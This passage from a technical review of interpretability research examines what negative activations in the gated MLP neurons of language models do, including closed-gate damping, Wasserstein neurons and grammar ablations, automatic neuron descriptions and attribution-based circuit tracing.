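A numerical example shows what enrichment and depletion neurons do when their activation is negative. Suppose u has length 1 and points towards "review", and v has length 0.1 and points either the same way (enrichment) or the opposite way (depletion). The residual stream has a component of 4 or −4 along the "review" direction, where −4 means it points away from that word. The gate pre-activation is 3 or −1.28, and for simplicity we assume normalisation changes nothing.

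| Gate pre-activation | "Review" component before | Activation | After an enrichment neuron | After a depletion neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 11.4 | 5.14 | 2.86 |
| 3 | −4 | −11.4 | −5.14 | −2.86 |
| −1.28 | 4 | −1.1 | 3.89 | 4.11 |
| −1.28 | −4 | 1.1 | −3.89 | −4.11 |

The two negative activations have opposite effects. At −11.4, the enrichment neuron strengthens the direction already present in the input, making a negative component more negative. At −1.1, it weakens the direction already present. The depletion neuron does the reverse in both cases. Whether a neuron strengthens or weakens a direction therefore depends on the gate and on the cosine between u and v, and can't be read from the sign of the activation. The last row corresponds to the "again" neuron, a depletion neuron, on texts with "once". Its linear weights point away from "again", the input points towards "again",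 and the gate is closed, so the neuron strengthens "again".

### How the shares change with depth

Gerstner and Schütze calculated these cosines for 12 models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, from six families (Gemma 2, Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen2.5 and Yi). In all 12, the median of cos(u, v) is positive in the early layers and negative in the last ones.

They describe Llama-3.2-3B as typical. A quarter of its neurons write along a direction they respond to, and the share rises to as much as half in layers 7 to 11 of 28. More than 80% of these neurons are conditional enrichment neurons. Fewer neurons in the last layers write this way, and those that do are often proportional change or depletion neurons. Other models depart from this pattern in some layers. In Yi-6B, conditional enrichment neurons make up 68% of the first layer. Their share then falls to almost zero before rising to about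 25% in each of layers 11 to 17. In OLMo-1B, conditional depletion neurons reach 17% of a layer just after the middle of the network.

Gerstner and Schütze propose that the early enrichment neurons build up information about a concept, and that the late depletion neurons remove whatever the model does not need to predict the next token. Most cosines are well below 1, which fits the first part, because a neuron that responds to "Ireland" might add a related concept such as "Dublin". They planned ablation experiments to test both parts.

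The weights alone cannot support the proposal, because they describe what a neuron does while its gate is open. In GLUScope's data, Gerstner and Schütze found a strong negative correlation between cos(u, v) and how often a neuron's gate is open. Neurons that write along the direction they respond to therefore tend to have their gates closed most often. On most tokens, an enrichment neuron in the early or middle layers may slightly weaken what it is supposed to enrich.

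A gated neuron with aligned weights and a closed gate reduces the direction it responds to, as does a plain neuron with opposed weights. This matters when comparing gated and plain models, because their weights show opposite patterns. Most of the plain neurons that Oh and colleagues trained write against the direction they respond to, and Gerstner and Schütze note that in GPT-2, which also has plain neurons, depletion is most common in the early layers rather than the late ones. Oh and colleagues point out that a gated neuron's weights can give the wrong sign for its average effect if its gate is usually closed.

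Most gated neurons can produce all four sign combinations because their gate and linear weights are roughly perpendicular. On random inputs, each combination would occur a quarter of the time. Perpendicular weights can still respond to the same concept. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, but each has a cosine of about 0.71 with (1, 1). Gerstner and Schütze call this double checking, and they argue that it makes a neuron more precise because both branches have to be positive for its activation to be positive. However, two negative branches also give a weak positive activation, as the "again" neuron shows.

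### The weaker end of other neurons

Gerstner and Schütze studied six neurons closely, one from each class. All are in OLMo's last four layers and have output vectors that affect a small set of tokens, which makes them easier to interpret than most. In four of the six, the largest activation in one direction was five to six times the largest in the other. For example, the neuron for "well" reached 18.63 after "Oh", where the text continued with ", well". Its lowest value was −3.66, in a phrase about trying to understand people "more", where the next word was "fully". Gerstner and Schütze found that the direction with the larger activations was often easier to interpret, and in those cases they described only that direction.

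In one neuron, positive and negative activations are nearly opposites. The activation is negative if the residual stream contains time-related words but not "when" itself, and this raises the score of "when". If those words are missing too, the activation is positive and the score of "when" falls. The negative side is stronger, at −6.14 compared with 2.67. Many of the largest negative activations occur on the word "at" in texts that seem to be machine paraphrases. Gerstner and Schütze suspect that the originals had "at once" and that the paraphrasing software treated "once" as a synonym of "when".

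They also looked briefly at about 40 other neurons, in most cases only at the weights. One in layer 25 has three weight vectors that all relate to cities. If its gate opens on "Paris" but the linear branch does not also indicate a city, the activation is negative and the neuron promotes readings other than a city, such as the French government. Its negative activations would therefore represent a related alternative, like the adverbs that compete with "again".

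A neuron in layer 30 comes closest to combining two unrelated concepts. Its positive activations promote "natural" and related words, while its negative ones promote tokens beginning with "inst". On "Massachusetts", for example, it promotes "Institute", as in the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. But its gate opens for "institute" and closes for "natural", so there is little reason to expect strong positive activations. A neuron's output vector can therefore promote unrelated groups of words in its two directions even if the model uses only one of them much.

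### Do the combinations have different functions?

The arithmetic implies that the four combinations write different things to the residual stream. The claim that each has its own nameable role is much less secure. Gerstner and Schütze support it in *GLUScope* with one neuron, which they had picked in 2025 because its effect on the vocabulary was unusually concentrated. They interpreted the texts themselves, already knowing what the weights indicated. They did not have independent readers judge the texts or test their descriptions on new ones. They found no pattern in two of the four combinations.

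They also ran no intervention. This matters less for the "again" neuron than for neurons in earlier layers, because it is in the last layer and no later layer can cancel or reuse its output. A positive activation does raise the score of "again", but without an ablation we don't know whether it raises the score enough to change any prediction. A suitable test would set only the closed-gate, negative-linear activations to zero and measure how much less often the model predicts "again" after "once".

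Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026), in *Closed Gates Leak*, intervened on closed gates, though for whole models rather than single neurons. They were studying why consecutive layers in many models partly cancel each other's contributions to the residual stream. Patrawala and colleagues had suggested in 2025 that each layer adds candidate features and the next selectively removes the unsuitable ones. To find the cause, Dam and Gopalakrishnan removed the previous layer's contribution from the input of an MLP block and measured how the block's output changed. If the output is smaller when the contribution is present, they call the reduction damping.

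In ten gated models, between 62% and 83% of gates were closed at a given token. Between 53% and 91% of neurons in the measured layers had linear weights and output vectors pointing broadly the same way, a looser criterion than Gerstner and Schütze's because it has no 0.5 threshold. Neurons with such weights and a closed gate accounted for 71% to 140% of the damping. The share can exceed 100% because other neurons work in the opposite direction. Thousands of these enrichment-like neurons each subtract a little of what they respond to, as in the third and fourth rows of the "review" example, and the effects add up.

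The damping was not selective. In every gated model, the block damped the same layer's contribution from a different token slightly more than the contribution the layer had just made. Taken together, the closed-gate combinations therefore do have a function, which is to shrink whatever the block receives, regardless of concept. Averages can hide exceptions, and Dam and Gopalakrishnan leave open whether the model singles out particular features.

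To test whether closed gates cause the cancellation, they trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on another 249 million tokens while gradually reducing the gate branch's negative outputs to zero. A control model had the same extra training without this change. The cosine between consecutive layers' contributions rose from −0.184 to +0.021 in the altered model, but only to −0.170 in the control. Three repetitions gave nearly identical results. The altered model's prediction error was 2.888, compared with 2.723 for the control, even after 118 million tokens of training with the negative outputs fully removed. A single run with Llama-3.2-1B showed the same pattern, with a larger loss of accuracy.

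This is good evidence that trained models rely on closed gates. But the intervention removes both closed-gate combinations at once, one that gives negative activations and one that gives positive ones. It doesn't affect the open-gate case, where the largest negative activations occur. It also provides little evidence about the "again" neuron, because neurons with opposed weights and closed gates contributed almost nothing to the damping. According to Dam and Gopalakrishnan, *Weakening Neurons* (Gerstner, AlQuabeh, Inui and Schütze, 2026) later found that neurons of that kind do have a strong effect when their gates are negative.

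A model trained from the start without closed-gate outputs may not need them. Dam and Gopalakrishnan also trained small, 51-million-parameter models from scratch. These reached an error of 3.439 without the negative part of the gate branch and 3.441 with it, though with only two repetitions the comparison could have missed a difference of up to about 0.01. The models without the negative part still damped their inputs about a third as much as the others, using neurons with open gates and opposed weights instead.

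## Negative values that separate grammatical words

Dam and Gopalakrishnan removed the negative outputs of all a model's gates at once, so their experiments do not show what any particular neuron contributes when its pre-activation is negative. Kong and colleagues instead selected about 1% of the neurons in each layer and set only those neurons' negative pre-activations to zero. Two of the three main models then did little better than chance on one of the two grammar tests.

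"Negative" here describes the input to the nonlinear function. The three main models (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B v0.3 and Qwen3 8B Base) have gated neurons, where this input is the gate pre-activation and a negative value means a closed gate. The activation can then have either sign, and the experiment does not cover the strongest negative activations, which need an open gate. Kong and colleagues also studied Pythia, a family of models with plain GELU neurons and public checkpoints from many stages of training. In Pythia, a negative pre-activation always gives a slightly negative activation.

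### Choosing neurons by the shape of their distribution

A histogram of a neuron's pre-activations over many tokens usually looks much like a Gaussian distribution. *Wasserstein Distances, Neuronal Entanglement, and Sparsity* (Sawmya, Kong and colleagues, 2024) reports a few neurons in every MLP block whose histograms look very different, often with several humps. These are called Wasserstein neurons, after the measure used to find them.

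To calculate this measure, they first rescale a neuron's values to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They then compare the result with the standard normal distribution:

WD = ∫₀¹ |F⁻¹(q) − Φ⁻¹(q)| dq

Here F⁻¹(q) is the number below which a share q of the neuron's rescaled values lie, and Φ⁻¹(q) is the same for the normal distribution. The Wasserstein distance (WD) is therefore the average distance the values would have to move to form a normal distribution. In Llama-2-7B, the distance is 0.050 for one ordinary neuron and 0.524 for one Wasserstein neuron. Kong and colleagues computed the distance on WikiText 2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and selected the neurons with the highest distances, about 1% of each layer.

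This way of choosing neurons favours common tokens, and the most common tokens in English are grammatical words and punctuation. Suppose a neuron's values are normally distributed except on one group of tokens, where they lie five standard deviations below the mean of the rest. If the group makes up 5% of the text, roughly the share of "the" in English, the distance is about 0.25. If it makes up 0.1%, the distance is about 0.01, which is less than the ordinary neuron's. The method would therefore miss a neuron that separated only the tokens of a rare subject.

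Wasserstein neurons also tend to give very different values to similar inputs. Sawmya and colleagues call this property mapping difficulty (MD). For pairs of tokens with input vectors xᵢ and xⱼ and pre-activations zᵢ and zⱼ, they compute

MD = mean of (|zᵢ − zⱼ| / N_z) / (|xᵢ − xⱼ| / N_x)

where N_x is the largest distance between any two inputs and N_z is the median difference between two pre-activations. A neuron scores highly if small differences between inputs produce large differences in its value.

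A weighted sum is enough to separate two similar inputs. The bias cancels, so the difference between their pre-activations is u · (xᵢ − xⱼ), where u is the neuron's input weight vector. For a given length of u, this difference is largest when u points along the direction in which the inputs differ. For example, two vectors of length 10 with a cosine of 0.98 are about 2 units apart. A neuron whose weight vector has length 1 and points along that difference separates them by about 2, whereas a random weight vector of the same length in 4,096 dimensions would typically separate them by about 0.03.

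Kong and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance as a stand-in for mapping difficulty, because largely the same neurons score highest on both measures. In each layer of Llama, 67% to 83% of the neurons in the top 1% on at least one measure were in the top 1% on both. Measures of skewness and of heavy tails agreed less well with these two.

Some of this agreement follows from the formulas. If all pairs of inputs were equally far apart, mapping difficulty would be the mean difference between pre-activations divided by the median difference. This ratio depends only on the shape of the distribution, and is 1.18 for a normal distribution and about 1.4 for the neuron that singles out 5% of its tokens. A high score alone therefore doesn't prove that a neuron separates similar inputs. Individual pairs are better evidence. In Pythia-1.4B, Sawmya and colleagues found a neuron whose values for fairly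 similar inputs differ by almost its whole range.

In GELU and SiLU models, the unusual part of the distribution lies mostly below zero. Kong and colleagues compare neurons from the second MLP block of two models. In Pythia 1.4B, most values lie near zero, with several humps below it. In OPT-1.3B, which uses ReLU, the main peak is below zero and the smaller humps are above zero.

The activation function may explain this. In a ReLU neuron, negative pre-activations send no training signal back to the weights, so training does not directly shape them. GELU and SiLU do send a signal back for negative values. However, OPT and Pythia also differ in training text and other design choices, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the activation function.

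### Similar words at different depths below zero

Kong and colleagues list the ten pairs of tokens that one Wasserstein neuron, number 5176, separates most relative to the distance between their input vectors. Most of the tokens are grammatical words, and in eight of the ten pairs both pre-activations are negative. One pair is "for" and "the". Their input vectors are fairly similar, but the neuron gives them clearly different negative values. A researcher who looked only at positive values would treat both words as inputs that do not activate the neuron.

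Other neurons in the second block of Pythia 1.4B make different distinctions. Neuron 1168 separates "and" from a variety of tokens, neuron 4457 separates prepositions from determiners such as "the" and "this", and neuron 4606 separates punctuation from everything else. For each neuron, Kong and colleagues counted the parts of speech in the 50 most separated pairs and found that some were far more common there than in the text as a whole. The measure selects for common tokens, so punctuation and determiners would probably appear often anyway, but the differences between neurons suggest that each makes its own distinction.

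Kong and colleagues measured how often both values in a pair are negative. In each layer of Pythia 1.4B, they took the 5% of neurons with the highest mapping difficulty and examined the 100 most separated of 1,000 pairs for each neuron. Pairs with two negative values made up at least 30% of those examined in every layer except the first, and were most common in the second. Pairs with two positive values were comparatively rare. In Llama, most of the widely separated pairs had one positive and one negative value, though pairs with two negative values were more common in early layers than in later ones.

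These counts use pre-activations, but later layers receive only activations. The examples below, calculated for a plain GELU neuron, show how much of a separation in pre-activations remains in the activations, and how much remains if all negative pre-activations are set to zero.

| Pre-activations | Activations | Difference in activation | Difference after zeroing |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.75 and −3 | −0.170 and −0.004 | 0.166 | 0 |
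| −3 and −5 | −0.004 and −0.000001 | 0.004 | 0 |
| 1 and −0.75 | 0.841 and −0.170 | 1.011 | 0.841 |
| 3 and 1 | 2.996 and 0.841 | 2.155 | 2.155 |

The pre-activations in the first two rows are about equally far apart, but only the first pair passes a noticeable difference to later layers. In Pythia, the share of pairs with two negative values therefore overstates how much the model can use this kind of separation. Gated neurons are less limited, because the linear branch can enlarge a small difference between two closed gates.

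### Zeroing only the negative values

Sawmya and colleagues had already shown that Wasserstein neurons matter to a model. When they removed many of the weights of 3% of the neurons in Llama-3-8B, the model's predictions worsened more if those neurons had the highest Wasserstein distance than if they had the largest means, variances or weights. But removing weights changes both the positive and negative values of a neuron, so this experiment could not show whether the negative values mattered.

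In the later intervention, Kong and colleagues replace each selected neuron's pre-activation z with max(z, 0) before applying the activation function. Because SiLU(0) and GELU(0) are both 0, the neuron adds nothing to the residual stream when its pre-activation is negative and works normally when it is positive. The intervention involves no further training or other change to the weights.

They used two controls:

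- **Random:** the same change to an equal number of randomly chosen neurons in each layer.
- **Perplexity-matched:** the same change to the neurons with the lowest Wasserstein distance, with enough of them altered to raise perplexity by the same amount.

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 6.5 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between 6.5 equally likely tokens. Altering 2% of the neurons doubled perplexity in Llama and Mistral, and altering 5% doubled it in Qwen. To match the damage from 1% of Wasserstein neurons with randomly chosen ones, Kong and colleagues had to alter about 50% of the neurons in Mistral, 35% in Llama and 20% in Qwen.

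An earlier workshop paper, *Input differentiation via negative computation* (Kong, Ning and Shavit, 2025), made a more limited claim. Its abstract reported that constraining negative values harmed the model's performance, and linked these values to grammatical and structural tokens. The final study tests that link with grammar benchmarks and compares the results with those for the perplexity-matched control and for other abilities.

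Both grammar benchmarks consist of sentence pairs that differ only slightly, such as "The keys to the cabinet are old" and "The keys to the cabinet is old". A model is correct if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. BLiMP has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs and covers a wide range of English grammar. TSE has about 350,000 pairs and concentrates on agreement between subject and verb, reflexive pronouns such as "himself", and words such as "ever" that normally need a negative context.

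The table gives accuracy in percent. The rows for other abilities are this report's averages of the published scores on eight benchmarks, which cover science questions, common sense, reading comprehension and truthfulness.

| Model | Test | Unaltered | 1% Wasserstein | Perplexity-matched | 1% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | BLiMP | 81.2 | 77.5 | 81.5 | 81.1 |
| | TSE | 84.4 | 55.2 | 85.9 | 84.1 |
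| | Other abilities | 73.8 | 69.9 | 63.3 | 73.9 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | BLiMP | 83.3 | 77.9 | 82.8 | 83.2 |
| | TSE | 84.6 | 54.6 | 87.2 | 84.5 |
| | Other abilities | 73.2 | 72.3 | 65.1 | 73.2 |
| Qwen3 8B Base | BLiMP | 82.5 | 80.6 | 81.3 | 82.4 |
| | TSE | 84.8 | 78.6 | 82.4 | 84.7 |
| | Other abilities | 74.9 | 72.9 | 73.2 | 74.8 |

In Llama and Mistral, altering 1% of Wasserstein neurons brings TSE close to chance and does modest harm elsewhere. Altering 40% or 50% of the other neurons leaves grammar intact but does much more harm elsewhere. Psychologists call this pattern a double dissociation. It is stronger evidence than a single loss because, if grammar were simply more fragile than other abilities, both interventions should damage it more.

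Qwen does not show this pattern. The Wasserstein intervention harms grammar more than the control does, but it also harms the other abilities slightly more (by 2.0 points compared with 1.7). Each intervention lowers scores more than the other on four of the eight benchmarks. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that the results vary between models. They also present averages over all three models, in which the dissociation reappears, but this depends on the results from Llama and Mistral.

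The matching in Llama was also imprecise. Altering about 35% of the neurons was enough to match the perplexity, but Kong and colleagues altered 40% for the benchmarks. This makes the grammar result more convincing, since grammar survived a slightly larger disturbance than the match required. It also exaggerates the control's damage to other abilities, though probably not enough to explain a gap of nearly seven points.

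Even in Llama, "syntax" is too broad a term for what the results support. Without these negative values, accuracy fell by 29 points on TSE but by less than 4 on BLiMP, which has broader coverage, so Llama can still judge most of the contrasts it normally can. The constructions in TSE may also depend on different mechanisms. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) found no single mechanism behind words such as "ever", perhaps because they depend on meaning as well as grammar.

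### Words, layers and training

Kong and colleagues compared the Wasserstein intervention with the perplexity-matched control in Llama, token by token, to find out which words became harder to predict. The Wasserstein intervention harmed predictions of determiners, punctuation, auxiliary verbs and particles more than the control did. It did no extra harm to predictions of nouns, main verbs, adjectives or adverbs. The researchers first subtracted the average difference between the interventions, so these results show where the damage is concentrated, not how large it is. Predictions of nouns may also have become worse, but by no more than the control would lead us to expect.

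Kong and colleagues divided Llama's 32 layers into eight groups of four and altered the Wasserstein neurons in each group separately. The effects were strongest in the early groups, and small amounts of damage accumulated with depth. This fits independent evidence from *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, which traced how a model handles sentences such as "I know what you bought", where "what" is the object of the final verb. Early MLP blocks encode the grammatical role of "what", and attention in the middle layers carries this information to the final verb.

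Kong and colleagues then zeroed the negative values in one Llama layer at a time. Grammar worsened more in layers where a larger share of the widely separated pairs had two negative values. They treat this correlation as only suggestive because, as the activation table above shows, zeroing erases the whole difference between two negative values but only part of the difference between a positive and a negative one. Layers with more pairs of negative values therefore lose more separation whether or not grammar depends on it.

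In Pythia, the unusual distributions appear early in training. The Wasserstein distance of the neurons that end up in the top 1% rises sharply over the first 25,000 steps, or about 50 billion tokens. Over the same period, pairs with two negative values go from very rare to common among the pairs that the most entangled neurons in the second layer separate most. Kong and colleagues found that the weights of Wasserstein neurons change faster than average early on and then settle. Sawmya and colleagues had not seen larger weight changes in these neurons, but they also found that the neurons appear early, within the first 10 to 20 billion tokens.

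Kong and colleagues applied the intervention to the same 5% of neurons in Pythia 1.4B at successive checkpoints. The further these neurons' activations had moved from a normal distribution, the more grammatical accuracy the model lost. Some increase over training is inevitable, since a model that has not yet learned grammar has no accuracy to lose. But the two controls showed little or no increase, so the growing dependence of grammatical accuracy is specific to these neurons.

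### Whether zero is a fair replacement

Ablation can exaggerate a neuron's importance by giving the model a combination of values that never occurred in training. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) argues that almost any intervention on a component creates such a combination, so the measured importance may partly reflect how the model behaves on impossible inputs. Ablation commonly replaces a neuron's value with zero, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral for the model.

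Zero is a mild replacement value in one respect, because GELU and SiLU neurons output almost nothing when their pre-activations are very negative, so later layers have often received values near zero from each neuron. But they have not received such values on tokens where the neuron normally outputs −0.17, or with more than a hundred neurons per layer changed in this way at once.

Suppose a neuron's activation is −0.17 on "for" and −0.05 on "the". Zeroing both values removes the difference of 0.12, which can help later layers tell the words apart, but it also removes a constant negative part to which those layers may have adapted. Replacing each value with their average, −0.11, would remove only the difference. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) recommends this approach, called mean ablation, because it removes the variation but keeps the constant part. Kong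 and colleagues do not include mean ablation among the four changes to the activation function they compare, so part of the harm from zeroing may come from losing the constant part.

The perplexity-matched control addresses part of this problem. It also replaces negative values with unfamiliar zeros, in far more neurons, yet grammar in Llama and Mistral survives, so unfamiliar zeros do not always harm grammar. But the control cannot separate the effect of losing the constant from that of losing the difference, because its neurons have more ordinary distributions and their constants may be smaller.

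As a further control, Kong and colleagues reversed the sign of each negative output but kept its size. For the top 2% of Wasserstein neurons, this raised perplexity from 6.50 to 2,277, more damage than zeroing either their negative or their positive pre-activations. The reversal largely preserves the vector length that the model uses for normalisation, so a change in that length probably does not explain the damage. They conclude that the sign itself carries essential information.

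This control is less helpful for judging the effect of unfamiliar values. Reversing an output of −0.2 moves it by 0.4, twice as far as zeroing, and to a positive value that the function never gives for that input. We would therefore expect more damage even if the negative sign had no special role. The published comparison also reports only perplexity, so it does not show whether grammar worsens more than other abilities.

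*ReLU Strikes Back* (2023) describes replacing the activation functions of Llama and Falcon models with ReLU, which removes the negative outputs of every neuron or gate, and then training the models on 30 billion more tokens. They quickly recovered their performance. *Bug or Feature²* (2026) reports similar results after one pass through the training data. MaxViT-Tiny, an image-recognition network, scored 70.30% with GELU and 70.15% after conversion to ReLU. These reports describe small losses or none, although Kong and colleagues suggest that the role of negative values may explain why such conversions struggle to recover fully.

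The results are compatible if models use the negative range without needing it. Training tunes a model's later layers to certain values, so removing those values suddenly does serious harm, but further training can move the information elsewhere. In Dam and Gopalakrishnan's experiments, small models trained from scratch did as well without closed-gate outputs as with them, which is consistent with this explanation.

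*ReLU Strikes Back* also found that the distribution of pre-activations barely changed during the extra training. Negative values kept their arrangement even when they could no longer affect the output. The shape of a neuron's distribution therefore cannot by itself show that the model uses it, and the evidence for that comes from the interventions.

### Separating similar inputs instead of opposing unrelated ones

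In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, a dimension is positive for one concept and negative for another, which may be entirely unrelated. Neuron 5176 instead gives words with similar vectors different values on the same side of zero. Kong and colleagues describe this as a complement to superposition, because the neuron separates closely related inputs, whereas superposition combines unrelated ones.

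Sawmya and colleagues have some evidence that the same neuron can both respond differently to different kinds of input and separate similar inputs. They divided the inputs to the second MLP block of Pythia-1.4B into 16 groups of similar vectors and recalculated each neuron's measures within the groups. Among the tenth of neurons with the highest Wasserstein distance from a normal distribution, 98% moved closer to normal, with a median fall in distance of 42%. Much of their unusual shape therefore comes from combining different kinds of input. Mapping difficulty fell by a median of only 9%, so these neurons still separated inputs within the same group.

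A neuron can also separate words in this way without its negative end standing for a concept. If "for" had a pre-activation of −0.75 and "the" had one of −3, a GELU neuron would have a larger effect on "for", even though "the" had the lower value. Such a neuron is better described by the words it separates along its range than by a theme for each end.

A neuron in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) has a clear but misleading theme at its negative end. In a small model trained on simple stories, its pre-activation reaches 3.5 to 3.9 on verbs of speech such as "whispered" and falls to between −7.2 and −6.4 on text dominated by "is" and "are". But GELU turns the neuron's average pre-activation of −2.0 into about −0.05, and turns −7 into practically zero. The output that later layers receive for "is" and "are" therefore differs from the output for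 an average input by only about 0.05, compared with more than 3.5 for the verbs of speech.

Neurons can also represent grammar with positive values. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) traces the neurons that one model uses to match verbs to their subjects. One neuron in layer 5 has an average activation of 3.307 on plural nouns, −0.102 on singular nouns and −0.105 on words that are not nouns. The last two averages are nearly identical, so the neuron represents the plural with positive values, and its negative values do not separate singular nouns from words that are not nouns.

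Some searches for grammatical units would miss those whose values differ only in sign. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compares the absolute values of entries in the residual stream and selects the 1% that differ most between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. An entry that was always 2 for grammatical sentences and −2 for ungrammatical ones would separate them perfectly, but this method would find no difference.

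## Automatic descriptions of both ends of a neuron's range

A person needs several minutes to work out what a neuron's extreme texts have in common, so hand analysis like that in GLUScope covers only a few neurons. In OpenAI's *language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), GPT-4 wrote and scored a description of every neuron in GPT-2. GPT-2 has plain neurons, so nearly all of their range is positive.

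In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) at Transluce, an AI research organisation, extended the idea to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model with gated neurons. For each of its 458,752 neurons, they produced one description of the positive end and another of the negative end. These descriptions, more than 900,000 in total, cost about $21,000. Their human annotator took 3.6 minutes per description, and at that pace the full set would have taken 55,000 hours.

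### From extreme texts to a description

Choi and colleagues combined a million chatbot conversations with 10 billion tokens of web text and cut everything into passages of at most 65 tokens. They divided the passages into three equal parts, one for writing descriptions, one for choosing between them and one for a final test. For each neuron, they collected the passages with the highest peak activation in one set and those with the lowest in another.

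Each set then went through the same steps separately:

1. An explainer model received 10 to 20 of the passages, with the most strongly activating tokens marked, and wrote a candidate description.
2. It repeated this with different selections of passages until there were 25 candidates.
3. A second model, the simulator, received a candidate and new passages without any markings. It predicted the size of the neuron's response to each token on a scale from 0 to 10.
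4. The candidate's score was the correlation between the predicted and actual values, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship. The candidate with the highest score became the neuron's description for that end.

The candidate descriptions for one neuron in the last layer show why the scoring step is needed. The neuron's top passages include a notice to shareholders, a software bug report, and sentences in Russian and Italian. A description about technical information or official documentation scored 0.01, while one that listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86. A reader looking for a common topic would have missed that the passages shared a pair of letters.

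### How well the descriptions predict activations

To compare machine and human descriptions, Choi and colleagues randomly chose 100 neurons and one end of each neuron's range. One of the researchers, who had scored best of four people in a trial, wrote the human descriptions. The scores below are averages on the final test passages.

| Simulator | Machine descriptions | Human descriptions | Neurons on which the machine scored higher |
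|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, trained for the task | 0.61 | 0.55 | 75 of 100 |
| Llama 70B, given instructions only | 0.38 | 0.34 | 65 of 100 |

The first simulator was trained on machine-written descriptions, so it may have picked up patterns of wording that mean nothing to a person. The machine's descriptions still scored higher than the annotator's with the second simulator, which had no such training, but by a smaller margin. The machine also had 25 attempts per neuron and the annotator about three. Since the best score rises with the number of attempts, part of the gap may come from the extra attempts rather than from greater skill at describing neurons.

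The published averages combine positive and negative ends. Splitting them by sign would probably reveal little, because chance determines which end of a gated neuron is positive, so both signs should be about equally easy to describe on average. Comparing each neuron's stronger end with its weaker one would be more useful. Gerstner and Schütze found that the stronger end was often easier to interpret, but they examined only six neurons closely. In several layers, Choi and colleagues' scores form two clusters, one high and one low. This could be because many neurons have one clear end and one obscure end, or because some neurons are clear at both ends and others at neither. Pairing each neuron's two scores would distinguish between these explanations.

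A high score mostly shows that a description fits the extremes, because the 25 passages used for choosing between candidates are the 20 most extreme ones and five random ones. The research group EleutherAI gives the example of a unit that responds to "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word 'stop'" is too broad, but a simulator using it can still achieve a high correlation. If "stop" made up one token in 10,000, there would be only about a 3% chance that any of the five random passages, at 65 tokens each, contained it, so the test would rarely expose the mistake.

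One description per end may also be too few. *NeuronScope* (2026) treats the texts that strongly activate a neuron as several groups, each with its own concept, and describes each group. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) also produces several descriptions per unit, on the grounds that a single one can miss some patterns. *NeuronScope* defines its groups by large activation values, so covering the negative end of a gated neuron would require running the procedure again.

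### Comparing the two descriptions of a neuron

Choi and colleagues report that the two ends of a neuron's range are often related, though they give no count. In their example, the lowest activations occur in passages about Portland, Puget Sound and other places in the Pacific Northwest. The highest occur in passages about East Coast breweries, ski routes in the eastern Sierra, and a timestamp in Eastern Standard Time. The eastern Sierra is in California, so the neuron seems to activate positively for "east" in general, not just for the East Coast.

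Other neurons have less obvious pairings. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) list the Transluce descriptions of both ends for the neurons that matter most in a test of subject–verb agreement. They also read the texts that produce the most extreme activations in five of these neurons. The second and third rows below use their reading, and the others use the automatic descriptions. Layers are numbered from 0.

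| Neuron | Positive end | Negative end | Possible connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5918, layer 23 | "Each", "one", "every one" | "None", "none of" | Opposites |
| 12056, layer 19 | Plural forms of "can" in Spanish and Portuguese | Plural subjects in English | Both plural |
| 13476, layer 30 | English names joined by "and" | Plural words in other languages | Both plural |
| 725, layer 19 | Production processes in chemistry | French words such as "pourrait" ("could") and "va" ("goes") | None evident |
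| 5187, layer 31 | "There", "here" | The letter "G" in connection with train stations | None evident |

The automatic descriptions probably make the two ends look less related than they are. The explainer describes one end at a time, so it may omit a property that both ends share. For neuron 12056, it described one end as the Portuguese word "podem" ("they can") and the other as direct references to objects or concepts. These descriptions seem unrelated, and Arora and colleagues found the link, the plural, only when they looked at the texts. An explainer given both sets of texts could be asked for a shared property as well as a difference.

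A person may also make the opposite mistake and see grammar in a handful of texts because they expect it. These neurons came from a test of grammatical number, where connections through the plural are more likely than elsewhere. The list also gives no score for how well each description predicts new text. Neurons 725 and 5187 are therefore good candidates for storing unrelated concepts at opposite ends, but one of each neuron's two descriptions might be wrong, or might describe extremes that chance produces in any neuron. Ruling this out would require high scores for both descriptions on new passages.

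### Tracing a computation through signed neurons

A description of the negative end matters more if the model uses that end. Arora and colleagues looked for the neurons that contribute to a particular answer, which together with the connections between them form a circuit. For each neuron they calculated an attribution score. In its simplest form, this is

attribution = a × ∂m/∂a

where a is the neuron's activation and m is the quantity to be explained, such as the model's score for the right answer. The second factor is the change in m per unit of change in a. If a neuron has an activation of −4 and each unit of increase would lower the answer's score by 0.5, its attribution is −4 × −0.5 = +2. The neuron supports the answer by being negative.

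This product does not depend on which end of the neuron we label positive. Relabelling turns −4 into +4 and −0.5 into +0.5, and the attribution remains +2. Doubling the activation and halving the output vector also leaves it unchanged, because the second factor halves. Attribution scores are therefore comparable between neurons, unlike raw activations.

Calculating the second factor exactly for a deep network gives noisy results, so Arora and colleagues simplified the network for this step. They fixed the attention weights, the normalisation and the scaling inside SiLU at their values for the given input. This reduces a gated neuron to the product of a gate branch and a linear branch. Crediting each branch with the whole product would count it twice, so each gets half. A gated neuron with an activation of −11.4 would pass −5.7 back through each branch.

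They tested the method on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, using sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", where the model should prefer "have" to "has". The preference m is the difference between the two words' scores. They selected the neurons with the highest attributions and replaced the activations of all others with their averages. Faithfulness is the share of the model's preference that survives:

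faithfulness = (m with only the circuit intact − m with everything replaced) / (m of the full model − m with everything replaced)

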